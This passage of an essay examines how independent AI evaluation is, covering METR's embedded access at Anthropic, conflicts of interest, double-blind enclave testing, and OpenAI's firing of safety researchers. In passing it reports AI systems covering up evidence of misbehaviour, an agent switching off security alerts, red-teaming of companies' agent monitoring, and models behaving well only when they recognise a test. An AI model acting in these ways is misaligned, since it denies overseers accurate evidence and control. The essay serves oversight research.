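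Checking identities would have stopped Moon's invented reviewers, but not the real reviewers at *PLOS ONE* who had undisclosed ties to authors. In AI evaluation, the evaluator's identity is rarely in doubt, so it is more useful to verify that the tested model is the one the company releases and that the log is complete. In October 2026, METR warned in *Updates*, its list of publications, that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It therefore wants companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

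Fixing the tests in advance makes it harder to investigate surprises. Nobody would have planned a test for an agent that reads an instruction about chat messages as permission to switch off security alerts. An evaluator can still run unplanned tests if it labels them as unplanned and doesn't use them to excuse a failure on a planned one. A public plan also lets the developer train for the test, as Truong and colleagues' theory predicts. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that reveals practically nothing about the plan but won't match it if anyone changes it.

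An outside grader may be less able than the model it replaces. In *Accepted but Wrong*, tests written by a different model accepted slightly more wrong repairs than tests written by the repairing model. Suppose a copy of a model misses 50% of the model's faults because it shares them, and a weaker outside model misses 60% of all faults, whether or not the copy catches them. Replacing the copy with the outside model would raise the share of missed faults to 60%, while using both would lower it to 30% but produce more false alarms. Adding an outside grader is therefore often better than substituting one, much as using several models to write a benchmark dilutes each model's mistakes.

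Full reporting could discourage testing, because an engineer who knows that every bad result will become public may stop running exploratory tests, which can be how a company first finds a problem. A less demanding rule would require the company to publish every result that influenced a decision to release a model, along with the number of runs behind each reported result, and to keep the complete log for auditors. The number of runs is easy to publish and often sufficient to correct a score that was the best of ten runs.

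Random assignment and central payment work best when there are many qualified evaluators, and AI safety has few. Spot checks are also harder than they were for pollution, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions but can only give another opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Planting known faults and counting how many the evaluator finds is a partial substitute. METR already tests companies' safeguards in a related way. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and another spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

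### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The most ambitious current arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish.

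Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not reveal the redacted content.

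This access improves on what METR had before. METR said that its non-public evidence for an October 2025 review came from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of it, so METR depended on the company to choose relevant documents and answer honestly. An embedded researcher can look for evidence the company did not offer, but still has to use the company's own systems.

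METR's capacity remains small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. Some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the time.

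Anthropic also had wider redaction rights in this assessment than those announced in October, because it could remove any non-public information. METR explains in the assessment that it responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table tells readers what kinds of evidence exist, which is some of what Grossman's buyers knew, although a developer can still cite confidentiality to justify the gaps.

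Anthropic's risk report shows that a public version can lose much of the information in the private one without containing a false sentence. In the public version, from August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

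A threshold set in advance does not prevent this kind of disagreement, because someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If no outsider had read both versions, the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

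Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff, uses the companies' models for free, and received $10 million, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders invest in Anthropic. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiner away.

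METR does not take payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need any one company's free model use to survive. But it still needs companies to give it access, which gives it a reason to accommodate them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the process. Companies could leave quietly, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions.

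METR (2026) nevertheless found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences. This is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but it cannot show how many criticisms METR softened or never made.

Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, where they attack new models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.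 It also says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but that neither exists yet.

The people running the evaluation at Accenture may know that a harsh verdict could harm an important business relationship, even though a firm that large could survive losing Anthropic as a client and has a reputation to protect. Anthropic and other developers could reduce this problem without waiting for a government, by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the evaluators. Stanciuc notes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

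### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Embedded evaluators see a lot of the company's information. Google DeepMind has tried an approach in which neither side sees what the other wants to protect. Normally, an evaluator testing a private model has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle read them. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour and that a competitor could copy.

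Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a way around this choice. Both sides place their material in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator cannot read. In outline, the procedure works as follows:

1. The developer submits the model and the evaluator submits the questions, both encrypted.
2. Each side inspects and approves the program that will process them.
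3. The enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running that program and no other, and the two sides then allow it to decrypt their material.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the evaluator receives the answers.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model since overtaken by newer Google models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the process. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a similar system in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2, so neither side had secrets to protect.

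The method gives much stronger protection than a promise not to keep records, and it addresses the problem of developers training on an evaluator's questions. But it does not hide the types of task, so a developer that knows an evaluator specialises in biology can still concentrate on biology. The evaluator also cannot examine the weights to check whether the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A fingerprint of the weights could settle this if the developer had to show that the released model had the same fingerprint.

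Secrecy also has a drawback for safety, because Google can't see the questions or the answers and so cannot easily find the cause of a failure or show that the answer key was wrong. The evaluator could release a sample of failed questions after the verdict and replace them before the next round. Both sides also have to trust the system, which ran on Google's cloud. Attacking the enclave would be much harder for its operator than reading an ordinary log, but outside specialists should test how hard.

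### Firms that hold private tests

Keeping a test secret from developers gives the test's owner considerable power. The owner decides which models to test, when to publish and whether an answer was wrong, and the public cannot check the questions. The owner may also depend on the companies it ranks for money or early access to new models.

In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its private mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Access does not prove misuse, but a reader who saw a high score before the disclosure would have assumed that OpenAI had no more access than its competitors. OpenMined, whose software enforces the secrecy in the double-blind pilot, also thanks Google, Microsoft and Meta for early funding. Such ties are hard to avoid because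 developers have most of the money in the field, and that is a reason to disclose them alongside the score.

A test owner could also sell practice questions or training data to the developers it evaluates. Even if the questions differ from those on the test, the buyer would learn from them which skills the test measures. Banning such sales might drive out owners who cannot fund a difficult test any other way. A more modest rule would require the owner to publish its contracts with developers, list everyone who has seen the questions and release old questions after a fixed period. Outsiders could then check past answer keys, but developers would also get more clues to the next test.

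### Whether findings lead to action

Even an independent evaluator achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. It classified 211 of these findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

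For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Because the count requires explicit credit, some of the remaining 86% of problems may have been repaired. A company might fix a fault without mentioning the evaluator, or without mentioning the fault. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have responded to 57% of the findings instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the original tests on later models. If a fault remained, the company could hardly claim to have dealt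 with it, though its disappearance would not show who deserved the credit.

Several critics of the current enthusiasm for access argue that access is not enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. An evaluator with access to a company's systems still needs a test that distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise stresses expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work.

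In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor of company accounts uses established methods to check claims written in a standard form. AI companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public, so that researchers can work out standards by debating it.

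Anthropic would reply that some evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, and that embedded evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. This argument is persuasive for security vulnerabilities and customer data, but less so for the methods behind a verdict, because other researchers can do little to test or improve a private evaluator's judgment.

A rule can also require independent evaluation of the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the people their products affect. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could follow all six rules and still certify something that matters little to job applicants.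 The people an AI system affects therefore need some say in what the evaluator tests, as well as in who does the testing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

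The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

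The public record does not show which account is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish careless handling of confidential information, even by someone who means well, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. In either case, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something unwelcome, and the evaluator could not easily detect that they were holding back. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, so cooperation between the two did not visibly collapse.

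None of the six rules directly protects the people who inform an evaluator. A company could specify in writing what staff may share, provide a channel that managers do not control, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputes. Clear terms would also help the company show that an employee had broken a known rule. Anthropic encouraged its employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, which is a good start, but employees will probably judge this encouragement by what happens to someone who shares embarrassing information.

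### How far the comparison with peer review holds

Some of the best remedies for problems in AI evaluation have no equivalent in peer review, because researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed, question a copy of it and, with access to the weights, examine its internal activity. This makes many questions much easier to answer. A journal would need thousands of papers to detect a modest fall in its acceptance rate, but an AI developer can have two graders score the same responses and compare the results within a day. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a journal for lacking evidence, especially about a grader it already uses.

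Even a thousand repeated trials can mislead evaluators, because a model that recognises a test may behave well every time and differently in real work. Authors also behave differently when reviewers are watching, but reviewers read the same paper that is published, whereas a model keeps acting after the evaluation, in situations the evaluator did not include. Most outsiders can also only send questions to a model, so they can reproduce its answers but not inspect how it produced them.

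Copies of a model are also riskier evaluators than like-minded colleagues. An editor who distrusts one group of specialists can look for a reviewer from another field, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so a mistake in a widely used grader can affect many evaluations at once. A compromised journal editor may handle dozens of papers over several years, while a model can grade thousands of transcripts for a single release. Peer review provides little evidence about errors on this scale, so the case for an outside answer key rests mainly on experiments with models.

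Reputation also works differently for AI models. Retractions stay on the records of named authors and editors for years, which allowed Richardson and colleagues to identify suspicious patterns. A model has no career to lose, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer can train the next version not to repeat a fault, which a journal can't do with an author, but only if someone has detected the fault. Deterrence therefore has to target the company, through lost customers, legal penalties or a public record of misleading evaluations.

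Such a record is harder to build for AI than for science. Any specialist can read a published paper, and readers publicly criticised many Hindawi papers before the publisher acted. Only Anthropic's staff and a few outsiders saw the most informative evidence about the company's research acceleration, and METR acknowledges that even they were uncertain how to interpret much of it. More evaluators would not necessarily help if none could tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake.

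For some difficult work, an evaluator can get an answer key without finding someone who can solve the problem. The evaluator can ask a model to predict the results of experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published, or plant a bug in a large program and ask the model to find it. Neither method covers every important task, but both take the answer from a source the model does not control.
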